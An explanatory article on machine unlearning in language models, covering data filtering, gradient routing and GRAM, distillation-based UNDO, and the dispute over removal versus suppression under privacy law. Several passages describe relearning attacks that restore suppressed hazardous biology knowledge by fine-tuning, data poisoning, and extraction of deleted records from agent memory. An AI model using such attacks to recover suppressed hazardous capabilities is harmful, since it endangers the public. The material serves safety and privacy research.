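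Filtering resisted fine-tuning much better. After O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, the filtered models still had little of the hazardous knowledge. The researchers estimated that these models withstood over ten times as much training as the best safeguards added to finished models. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

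The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and the researchers conceded that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They expected a shortage of good training material to hinder attackers more than a lack of computing power, since even WMDP's fairly harmless contents had been expensive to prepare. They did not test how much truly dangerous text an attacker would need.

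The filtered models could also use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Casper's "bioterror-scoped" model was supposed to fail even when given such information. Circuit breaking blocked these answers, but no combination of defences held up when the model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract. The test may exaggerate the danger, because the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had read the abstract.

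Filtering also seems to work better for keeping out knowledge than for preventing behaviour. Models that other researchers had trained after filtering out toxic text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that a model needs no precise information to be rude, whereas knowledge of a laboratory technique comes from a small number of documents that a developer can leave out.

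### Confining a subject to part of the model

A model trained on filtered data lacks the same knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers. A company could train a separate model for each group of users, but five versions would cost five times as much to train. The company would also need accurate labels, because a filtered model learns from every hazardous document that the filter misses. Gradient routing is meant to solve both problems.

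In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the developer choose which parameters learn from which examples. They called their procedure for removing a subject Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. **Expand.** Add new neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. **Route.** Train the whole model from scratch. On selected words in the unwanted text, slow or even reverse the learning of the original neurons in those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
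3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on the remaining text to repair the damage.

They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. Filtering resisted relearning best when they labelled all of these stories, but gradient routing did better than filtering when they labelled only some. They attribute this to an effect they call absorption. The labelled stories teach the new neurons about forests, and those neurons help predict the unlabelled forest stories. The model makes fewer errors on these stories, so the original neurons have less to learn from them.

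Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. With complete labels, and adjusting for this general damage, gradient routing prevented relearning no better than RMU. In a 700-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 words or word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons initially raised the loss more on ordinary web text than on hazardous biology. After some repair and brief retraining on two hazardous documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology and 0.03 higher on web text, so the lasting effect was selective but small.

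Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced the damage with a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology:

1. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer (the parts that relate words to one another) and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in its multilayer perceptron.
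2. When the model trained on a biology article, all of its parameters helped to predict the text, but only the reserved ones changed.
3. On a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them.
4. On everything else, they trained the model normally, in case some of it contained unlabelled biology.
5. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

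At any given level of general ability, the resulting model had less biology knowledge than a filtered one. The method required about 5% more computation. The researchers then trained several models on biology until they matched an unfiltered model. The RMU model took 50 steps, and a model trained on data with only biology articles removed took 325. The SGTM model took 350, as did a model trained with a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

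Shilov and colleagues measured absorption with a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. This leakage fell as the model grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. All these models were too small for a meaningful WMDP score, and removing encyclopedic biology is a much cruder task than separating hazardous virology from the rest.

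### GRAM

In July 2026, researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic extended the idea to several subjects at once. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduced gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that adds a small module for each sensitive subject beside the main multilayer perceptron in every layer. Their most realistic model had 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

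1. When the model trains on a virology paper, the shared parameters and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module always learns from it, but the shared parameters learn only half the time.
2. On general text, the shared parameters always learn. One time in five, a randomly chosen module is also active, so that the rest of the model gets used to its presence.
3. On unlabelled text, every module takes part and learns.
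4. Once the model is in use, the company switches on only the modules that a user has permission to use. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run.

Cloud and colleagues mentioned the similarity to SISA, which also removes data by dropping the part of the system that learned from it, but the comparison holds only up to a point. Unlike SISA's models, which share nothing, GRAM's modules rely on a large shared core that learns some virology directly. GRAM can also remove only the subjects that someone chose before training, whereas SISA can delete any record.

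Roland and colleagues showed what the shared core contributes by comparing GRAM with DEMix, an earlier design that has a separate module for each subject and no shared one. They used children's stories on 48 topics, four of them removable. Each score below is a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the stories as well as the tested model does. It should be high for general stories and the retained topic, and low for removed topics. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model as uncertain as possible about unwanted text.

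| Method | General stories | Retained topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

DEMix did badly at everything because each module had to learn basic English from its own small share of the stories. SISA's models lost accuracy on ImageNet for much the same reason. Even the model trained on filtered data scored 0.78 on the removed topics, since a model that has learned from other children's stories can predict much of a story about aliens.

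On the realistic subjects, GRAM matched filtering about as closely. A simpler method, which trains one model on filtered text and then adds a small set of extra parameters for each subject, did too. GRAM was better when several subjects were switched on together and when half the training text had no labels. With half the text unlabeled, its score on removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both alternatives.

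In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the difference between filtered and unfiltered models on removed subjects grew with size, and GRAM followed the filtered models closely. The two largest sizes had only one training run each. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, and did not test whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and says it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

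### Copying an unlearned model into a new network

Filtering and routing have to start before training. For models that already exist, Lee, Foote and colleagues proposed distillation, or training one model to reproduce another's predictions, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models.

They first trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until the two gave almost identical predictions on text in both languages. Judged by its outputs, the unlearning was nearly perfect. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random parameters and learned only by imitating the English model, was as slow as the English model. TOFU's forget quality, which privacy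 researchers use to test unlearning, also compares outputs with those of a retrained model, so even a perfect score would not rule out that the knowledge is still in the parameters.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the English-only model, which a developer would not normally have, with an unlearned model. They suppressed the unwanted ability using gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU, then trained a new network from random parameters to imitate the unlearned model. The new network learns the unlearned model's behavior without inheriting the parameters that still contain the suppressed ability. It resisted relearning much better than the unlearned model and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data.

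Training a new network costs nearly as much as retraining, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it by distillation. They called this UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The damage follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where θ<sub>suppressed</sub> is the parameters after unlearning, *N* is random noise and β sets its strength. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at α = 1 nothing of it is left. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60–80% of the computation, with labels for only 0.01% of the training text.

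That saves 20–40% of a retraining run, compared with the roughly 90% that ten SISA shards save on a single deletion. UNDO also requires the original model to be trained first, so a developer who has not yet started training would use less compute by filtering the data beforehand, provided that it can label the data well enough. UNDO makes more sense for an existing model, or for a company that was going to distil its model anyway.

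The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and it made unlearning on WMDP more resistant to relearning. But the treated model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and some other methods balanced robustness and general ability about as well. The researchers blamed the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

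Distillation would not satisfy someone who had asked for their data to be deleted. The new network trains on text that needs no labels, so that text can still include the unwanted documents. In the language experiment, half of the original training data was Korean. Lee and colleagues require only that the ability be hard to restore.

### Who decides what to leave out

A company that retrains a model without an interview with the novelist Marta Lind can use its records to show that the interview was not in the training data, but a company that filters out hazardous biology has to rely on a classifier to identify it among millions of documents.

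That judgement is often wrong. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* has 98% recall and 44% precision. In a collection with 1,000 hazardous documents, it would catch 980, miss 20 and wrongly flag about 1,250 harmless ones. In a privacy request, a missed copy of Lind's interview leaves facts about one person in the model, but one of the 20 missed documents might explain the step that an attacker could not work out alone.

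Researchers do not yet know whether missed documents will matter more in larger models. The GRAM experiments suggest that filtering works better as models grow, but they assume correct labels. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research in which a roughly constant number of malicious documents was enough to influence models of any size. If the same is true of hazardous papers, larger models will need more accurate filters. Absorption would help, because a missed document would mostly change parameters that the developer later deletes, but nobody has tested it in a commercial-sized model.

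The classifier also needs a definition of what is hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP as their target instead of attempting a definition. They drew their list of suspicious terms from the papers behind WMDP's questions and attacked the models with the same papers, so their filter was well matched to the test and might do worse on hazardous biology that WMDP does not cover. A filtered model might also learn enough from general biology texts to help with a weapon, as Cloud and colleagues warned and Barez and colleagues later argued.

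Some developers of leading models have said they filter hazardous material from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Outsiders would need that information to judge a filtered model.

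## Why did it matter that both aims were called unlearning?

Researchers have used the word "unlearning" both for training a model without certain data, such as virology papers, and for treating a model with RMU after it has learned from that data. After RMU, further training can bring much of the knowledge back. Specialists can usually tell which kind of unlearning a paper is about, but regulators, judges and people who ask a company to delete their data mostly have to rely on the developer's description.

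### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues, a group of more than 30 specialists in machine learning, law and policy, argued in December 2024 that "unlearning" had come to cover two different goals, removal and suppression. They published a version of the argument at NeurIPS in 2025. The field was growing fast, and 428 of the 810 unlearning papers they found in an online research archive were from 2024. Of the 790 posted since 2016, only 106 mentioned the GDPR or the right to be forgotten in the abstract. That undercounts the privacy papers, because the group did not search the full texts, but it suggests that many researchers did not present their work as a response to the law.

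Removal concerns particular examples in the training data. The developer trains a new model without them, or uses a scheme such as SISA to reduce the retraining. Bogen and colleagues called schemes like SISA structural removal instead of exact unlearning, the field's usual term, because readers could take "exact unlearning" to mean that such a method can unlearn anything exactly.

Suppression concerns what a model produces. The developer can fine-tune the model so that certain answers become unlikely, or leave the model unchanged and add a filter that blocks certain questions or answers. Bogen and colleagues thought most unlearning methods for generative AI fell into this group and had more in common with alignment training than with unlearning. They counted NPO among these methods, although Zhang and colleagues had evaluated it by comparing it with a retrained model.

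Suppressing material can even require a company to keep it. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so its developer probably trained it on pictures of him. Facebook once asked people to upload their own intimate images so it could find and take down copies on its platform.

### Five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues described five ways in which people's hopes for unlearning differ from what the methods can do:

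1. Suppressing an output does not remove the data behind it. If a law requires a company to take someone's record out of its training data, fine-tuning the model to stop repeating the record would probably not be enough.
2. Removing data does not guarantee that the model stops producing similar output. CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. These included personal photographs of Mickey Mouse, taken at places such as Disney World, and the model can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse.
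3. Changing a model does not settle what it will produce when a user supplies more information. Suppose a company retrains a model without one patient's records. A user who types in the patient's age and address may still get a correct guess about the patient's illness, because the model learned from similar patients.
4. Controlling a model does not control what people do with its answers. Someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule may need only an explanation of one ordinary reaction.
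5. Unlearning changes things that nobody meant to change. A model that no longer draws Spiderman may also fail to draw a parody of him, which American copyright law may allow, or other heroes in red and blue.

Some of these problems have causes other than the name. People can misuse any model's answers, whatever its safeguards are called, and better methods can reduce side effects. The shared name causes harm when someone treats removal and suppression as interchangeable, because a company can then offer one to a person who needs the other.

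### Which one does each aim need?

Privacy does not always require removal. For search engines, the right to be forgotten is a right to suppression, although researchers cite it more often than any other right as a reason for removal. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how widely Google had to apply it, and required measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching the delisted links by searching for the person's name. The court did not necessarily require Google to delete the information from its storage, and Bogen and colleagues considered output suppression the closest match to this version of the right.

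Suppression does not help if a person, such as the novelist Marta Lind, objects to any use of their data. In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) compared this to a state collecting detailed records of its citizens' movements. Citizens may object even if the state convincingly promises never to use the records, because they think it should not have them.

Aslam and colleagues, who approached unlearning through ethics and the theory of knowledge, distinguished three kinds of forgetting:

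- The system never had the information, or lost it so completely that it might as well never have had it.
- The system had the information and lost it imperfectly.
- The system still has the information but withholds it.

Their example of imperfect forgetting involves an invented man called Dorian, whom anonymous posts falsely accuse of fraud. The posts have disappeared from the web, but a language model trained on them repeats the accusation whenever someone asks about him. Dorian wants the accusation removed from the model, but he wants the model to still describe him as an entrepreneur and a skilled gardener. Approximate unlearning aims at this kind of selective change, but it can't guarantee that no trace of the accusation remains.

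GitHub Copilot, which writes code, is an example of withholding. Users found that it could produce code nearly identical to public code it had trained on. Microsoft and GitHub added a filter that blocks exact matches, but the model kept what it had learned. Aslam and colleagues argued that even a perfect filter might not satisfy someone who objects to the model having learned from their work.

Aslam and colleagues also challenged the assumption that complete forgetting is too expensive to demand. Stability AI trained version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, after removing explicit images from the data. Artists had asked the company to remove their work too, and its founder confirmed that it had not. Aslam and colleagues concluded that the company could retrain and had chosen whose complaint to act on. The example suits their argument, because a developer already training a new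 version can leave data out at little extra cost. A company that receives deletion requests every week for a finished language model cannot do the same. The older version of Stable Diffusion also kept circulating, so retraining did not undo its release.

Safety does not always call for suppression either. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters and watch for attacks. Bogen and colleagues pointed out that developers cannot rely on such filters for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the parameters can run the model without them. A developer who wants to publish a model without hazardous knowledge therefore needs something much closer to removal.

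### What researchers gained from the shared name

The shared name made it easier for researchers pursuing the two aims to use each other's work. For example, Li and colleagues tested the field's older methods on WMDP, and others later ran RMU on TOFU. The name was only partly responsible, though, since RMU's central idea came largely from interpretability researchers, who did not call their work unlearning.

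The word "unlearning" also drew attention to what remained inside the model. A filter succeeds if nothing forbidden gets past it, and nobody expects refusal training to erase what a model knows. But when researchers claim that a model has unlearned something, others can reasonably ask whether the knowledge is still there. Deeb and Roger asked this, as did Shone and Dunlap. Most of the methods did badly by this standard, which people applied because the methods were called unlearning.

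Tougher tests then spread to privacy benchmarks. In their September 2026 survey of unlearning for language models, Xu and colleagues found that the WMDP study had tested whether unlearned information could be recovered, but the original TOFU study had not. By 2026 Gupta and colleagues were running recovery attacks on models that had unlearned TOFU's fictional authors. Such tests became common because of concern about people who might want weapons, but they also benefit someone who asks a company to delete their address.

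### What the shared name blurred

A method that scores well for one aim can score badly for the other, even on the same benchmark. Dorna and colleagues ranked methods on TOFU by a single number that combines forgetting, privacy and general ability. Xu and colleagues note in their survey that leaving out privacy reverses the ranking in favour of gradient difference. The last column below is the harmonic mean of forgetting and general ability alone, calculated from the published scores.

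| Model or method | Score with privacy | Score without privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 0.009 | 0.87 |

The ranking of methods reverses completely when privacy does not count. The retrained model, which privacy research treats as ideal, falls to last because it can still guess some facts about authors who were not in its training data. A safety team that wanted as little as possible left of the forgotten material, and did not mind if outsiders noticed the deletion, would choose gradient difference, which would be the last choice of a company answering a deletion request.

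The shared name can also make work on one aim seem more credible because of work on the other. A reader who knows that unlearning has mathematical guarantees may assume that they apply to RMU, but the proofs behind certified removal do not cover it. The retraining baseline has gained authority in the same way, for example when Shankar and colleagues applied it to hazardous knowledge. Conversely, a WMDP score near random guessing does not show whether an attacker could detect someone's medical record in the training data.

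### Drift from the original definition

In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, published in January 2026, Xu and colleagues complained that privacy research itself had drifted from its definition, because near-copies of a deleted example can preserve its influence. They measured influence by mutual information, *I*, which is how much one thing reveals about another. If *x* is the deleted sample, *y* a similar sample that stays and *M* the model, then

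$$I(y; M) = I(y; M \mid x) + I(x; y; M)$$

The first term on the right is what only *y* contributes to the model, and the second is what *x* and *y* contribute in common. Suppose *x* is Lind's interview and *y* is a blogger's paraphrase of it. Most of what the model learns from the paraphrase is also in the interview, so the second term is large. Deleting the interview leaves that common part in place, so the interview's influence never reaches zero.

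Experiments suggested that leaving samples similar to the target in the training data could make the target harder to unlearn. The language model could still answer new questions resembling the ones it was supposed to forget. Adding techniques from robustness training, which prepares a model for small changes in its input, improved the results.

The history is less clear than Xu and colleagues' complaint implies, because they were proposing a stricter standard than the one the field began with. Cao and Yang compared a system with one retrained on the remaining data, so retraining passes their test by definition, even if that data includes a paraphrase. Their idea of lineage covered whatever the system had computed from a record, which excludes a blogger's paraphrase collected separately. Xu and colleagues also wrote that privacy laws such as the GDPR require the complete removal of specific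 data's influence, while Bogen and colleagues regarded the GDPR's application to trained models as an open question.

Their standard makes privacy unlearning more like safety unlearning. A developer who has to remove everything that resembles Lind's interview, whoever wrote it, faces much the same problem as one who has to remove knowledge of virology. Safety researchers had stopped asking which documents a model learned from, and some privacy researchers now wanted developers to do more than delete the documents a person had named.

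### Did anyone mistake hiding for deletion?

In May 2024, the interim international report by Bengio and colleagues said that machine unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities". Later experiments suggest that "remove" was too strong a word for the methods of the time, although the report's caution about robustness gave officials some warning.

News coverage was similarly mixed. Bogen and colleagues cite, among other items, a March 2024 University of Texas release about how unlearning helps generative AI "forget" copyrighted and violent content, and a July 2024 TechCrunch headline about how making models forget undesirable data hurts their performance.

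The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, seems to have avoided the confusion. It adopted the first version of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) on 7 July 2026. According to Privacy World's legal commentary *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the draft acknowledges that nobody can easily make a model unlearn what it has learned, but its requirements do not always take this limit into account.

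The draft also distinguishes between measures that can be confused when they are all called "unlearning". For sensitive data, such as health information, IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* describes deletion from the dataset immediately after collection and stronger output filters later. A summary by the law firm Revera, *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, adds resistance to data extraction during the model's development and also mentions model unlearning. A company that followed the draft could hardly describe its output filter as deletion.

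Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping* (2026) reports that the guidelines were still a draft and that the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026. The law firm also warns that companies using another developer's model can face enforcement if they fail to check whether that developer processed personal data unlawfully. These companies therefore have a reason to ask what a supplier means by "unlearned".

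### How European privacy law treats a trained model

The EDPB had already set out a test for anonymous AI models in its Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, it must be very unlikely that anyone could identify, directly or indirectly, the people whose data went into the model, or extract their data from it. EU privacy law does not apply to anonymous data, so developers have a strong reason to want their models to pass. The EDPB also adopted general guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's privacy regulator, the IDPC.

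This test is closer to the attacks that safety researchers use than to the retraining baseline, because it depends on what someone could get out of the model and does not require the model to match one trained without the data. A method might pass if it hid a home address so well that no realistic attack could recover it. Only teaching the model to refuse would probably fail, because a successful jailbreak could still extract the address.

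A model that fails the anonymity test can still be lawful. In the opinion, the EDPB (2024) said that measures that make people harder to identify can help a company show its use of personal data was necessary, even if they fall short of anonymity. It said regulators should also weigh the risk of membership inference and data extraction, and consider whether the developer has limited harmful uses such as deepfakes and phishing. People have a right to object when a company relies on its legitimate interests as the legal basis for using their data. The opinion covers misuse and personal data in the same assessment, but under separate headings.

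American copyright suits could give the retraining baseline another use. Suppose an artist sues because a model's picture looks too much like her own. The company could retrain the model without her work and argue that, if the new model produces a similar picture, her work did not cause the resemblance. Bogen and colleagues called this reasoning tempting but incorrect. Copies of the work, or other people's pictures based on it, may remain in the training data. Training is also partly random, so two models trained on identical data can produce different pictures from the same prompt. Differences between the original and retrained models would be weak evidence for the artist too.

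### A widening list of uses

Unlearning might also help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to risk. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) identifies six possible uses: improving accuracy, reducing bias, resisting attacks that extract confidential data, undoing data poisoning (already a concern for Cao and Yang), limiting other risks from generated content, and respecting copyright.

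Each use of unlearning needs its own test. Marino and colleagues argued that if a company removes mislabelled examples to make a medical system more accurate, the test should be the system's accuracy, and the company need not prove that the examples left no trace. Finding only some of the bad examples might be enough, although they cited other work suggesting that partial removal can backfire. They also thought that unlearning could not repair a breach of the Act's rules on training data quality, because those rules apply to the dataset itself.

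Hazardous knowledge falls under the Act's requirement that developers of the riskiest general-purpose models reduce "systemic risk". A first draft of the accompanying code of practice listed cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers among those risks. A developer could therefore cite unlearning under the same law both as a way to respect copyright and as a way to keep a model from helping with weapons, but would need different evidence for each.

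The survey by Xu and colleagues extends the list to correcting bias, replacing outdated facts and controlling AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools and stored memories. One study it describes planted made-up strings in 50 conversation histories and then deleted the original records, but attackers could still extract some of the strings from summaries the system had stored. The leakage score for the worst-affected part of the memory was 0.20 with one model and 0.22 with another. Rewriting the summaries after the deletion reduced the scores to 0.11 and 0.10, and deleting every stored version reduced them to zero. The leak is close to the problem Cao and Yang described in 2015, because the system computed the summaries from the deleted records.

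ToolDelete, another method the survey covers, makes an agent lose its learned ability to use a particular tool. Removing this capability doesn't affect the files or messages the agent has already produced with the tool. Agent unlearning now includes both deleting a user's stored conversation and removing an agent's ability to use a tool.

### Other names

The problem has had other names. In 2001 Cauwenberghs and Poggio studied how to remove training examples from a simple type of classifier and called this decremental learning. Lawyers use "algorithmic disgorgement" or "model destruction" for a regulator or court requiring a company to delete an entire model. Safety researchers and the interim international report have written of removing hazardous capabilities, a phrase that makes the aim clear but implies more than a low score on WMDP can show.

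Researchers who have tried to tidy up the vocabulary draw its boundaries in different places:

| Who proposed the terms | Retraining without the data | Fine-tuning a finished model | Filtering its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogen and colleagues | Removal | Output suppression | Output suppression |
| Marino and colleagues | Unlearning | Unlearning | Not unlearning |
| Aslam and colleagues | Exact forgetting | Imperfect forgetting | Suppression |
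| Xu and colleagues (survey) | Reference for judging removal | Parametric unlearning, which may fail | Behavioural suppression |

Marino et al. and Bogen et al. largely agree about retraining and filters. They disagree mainly about fine-tuning, which includes nearly all the methods researchers have applied to language models. Marino et al. call it unlearning because it changes the parameters, while Bogen et al. call it suppression because it comes without a guarantee.

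Deeb and Roger's results suggest that neither rule is quite right. In their tests, gradient difference seemed to suppress knowledge from pretraining but may have removed facts added by fine-tuning, so knowing which method was used isn't enough to tell whether the knowledge was removed. The survey by Xu and colleagues treats a change to the parameters as an attempt at removal that still needs evidence. Under that rule, a developer has to test each model before saying that it has unlearned anything.

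Plainer descriptions would help people outside the field more than a new technical term. A company could tell Marta Lind that it has retrained its model without her interview, that it has fine-tuned the model to stop repeating the interview, or that it blocks answers about her. In each case she would know what to ask next, but she would not if the company said that its model had unlearned her.
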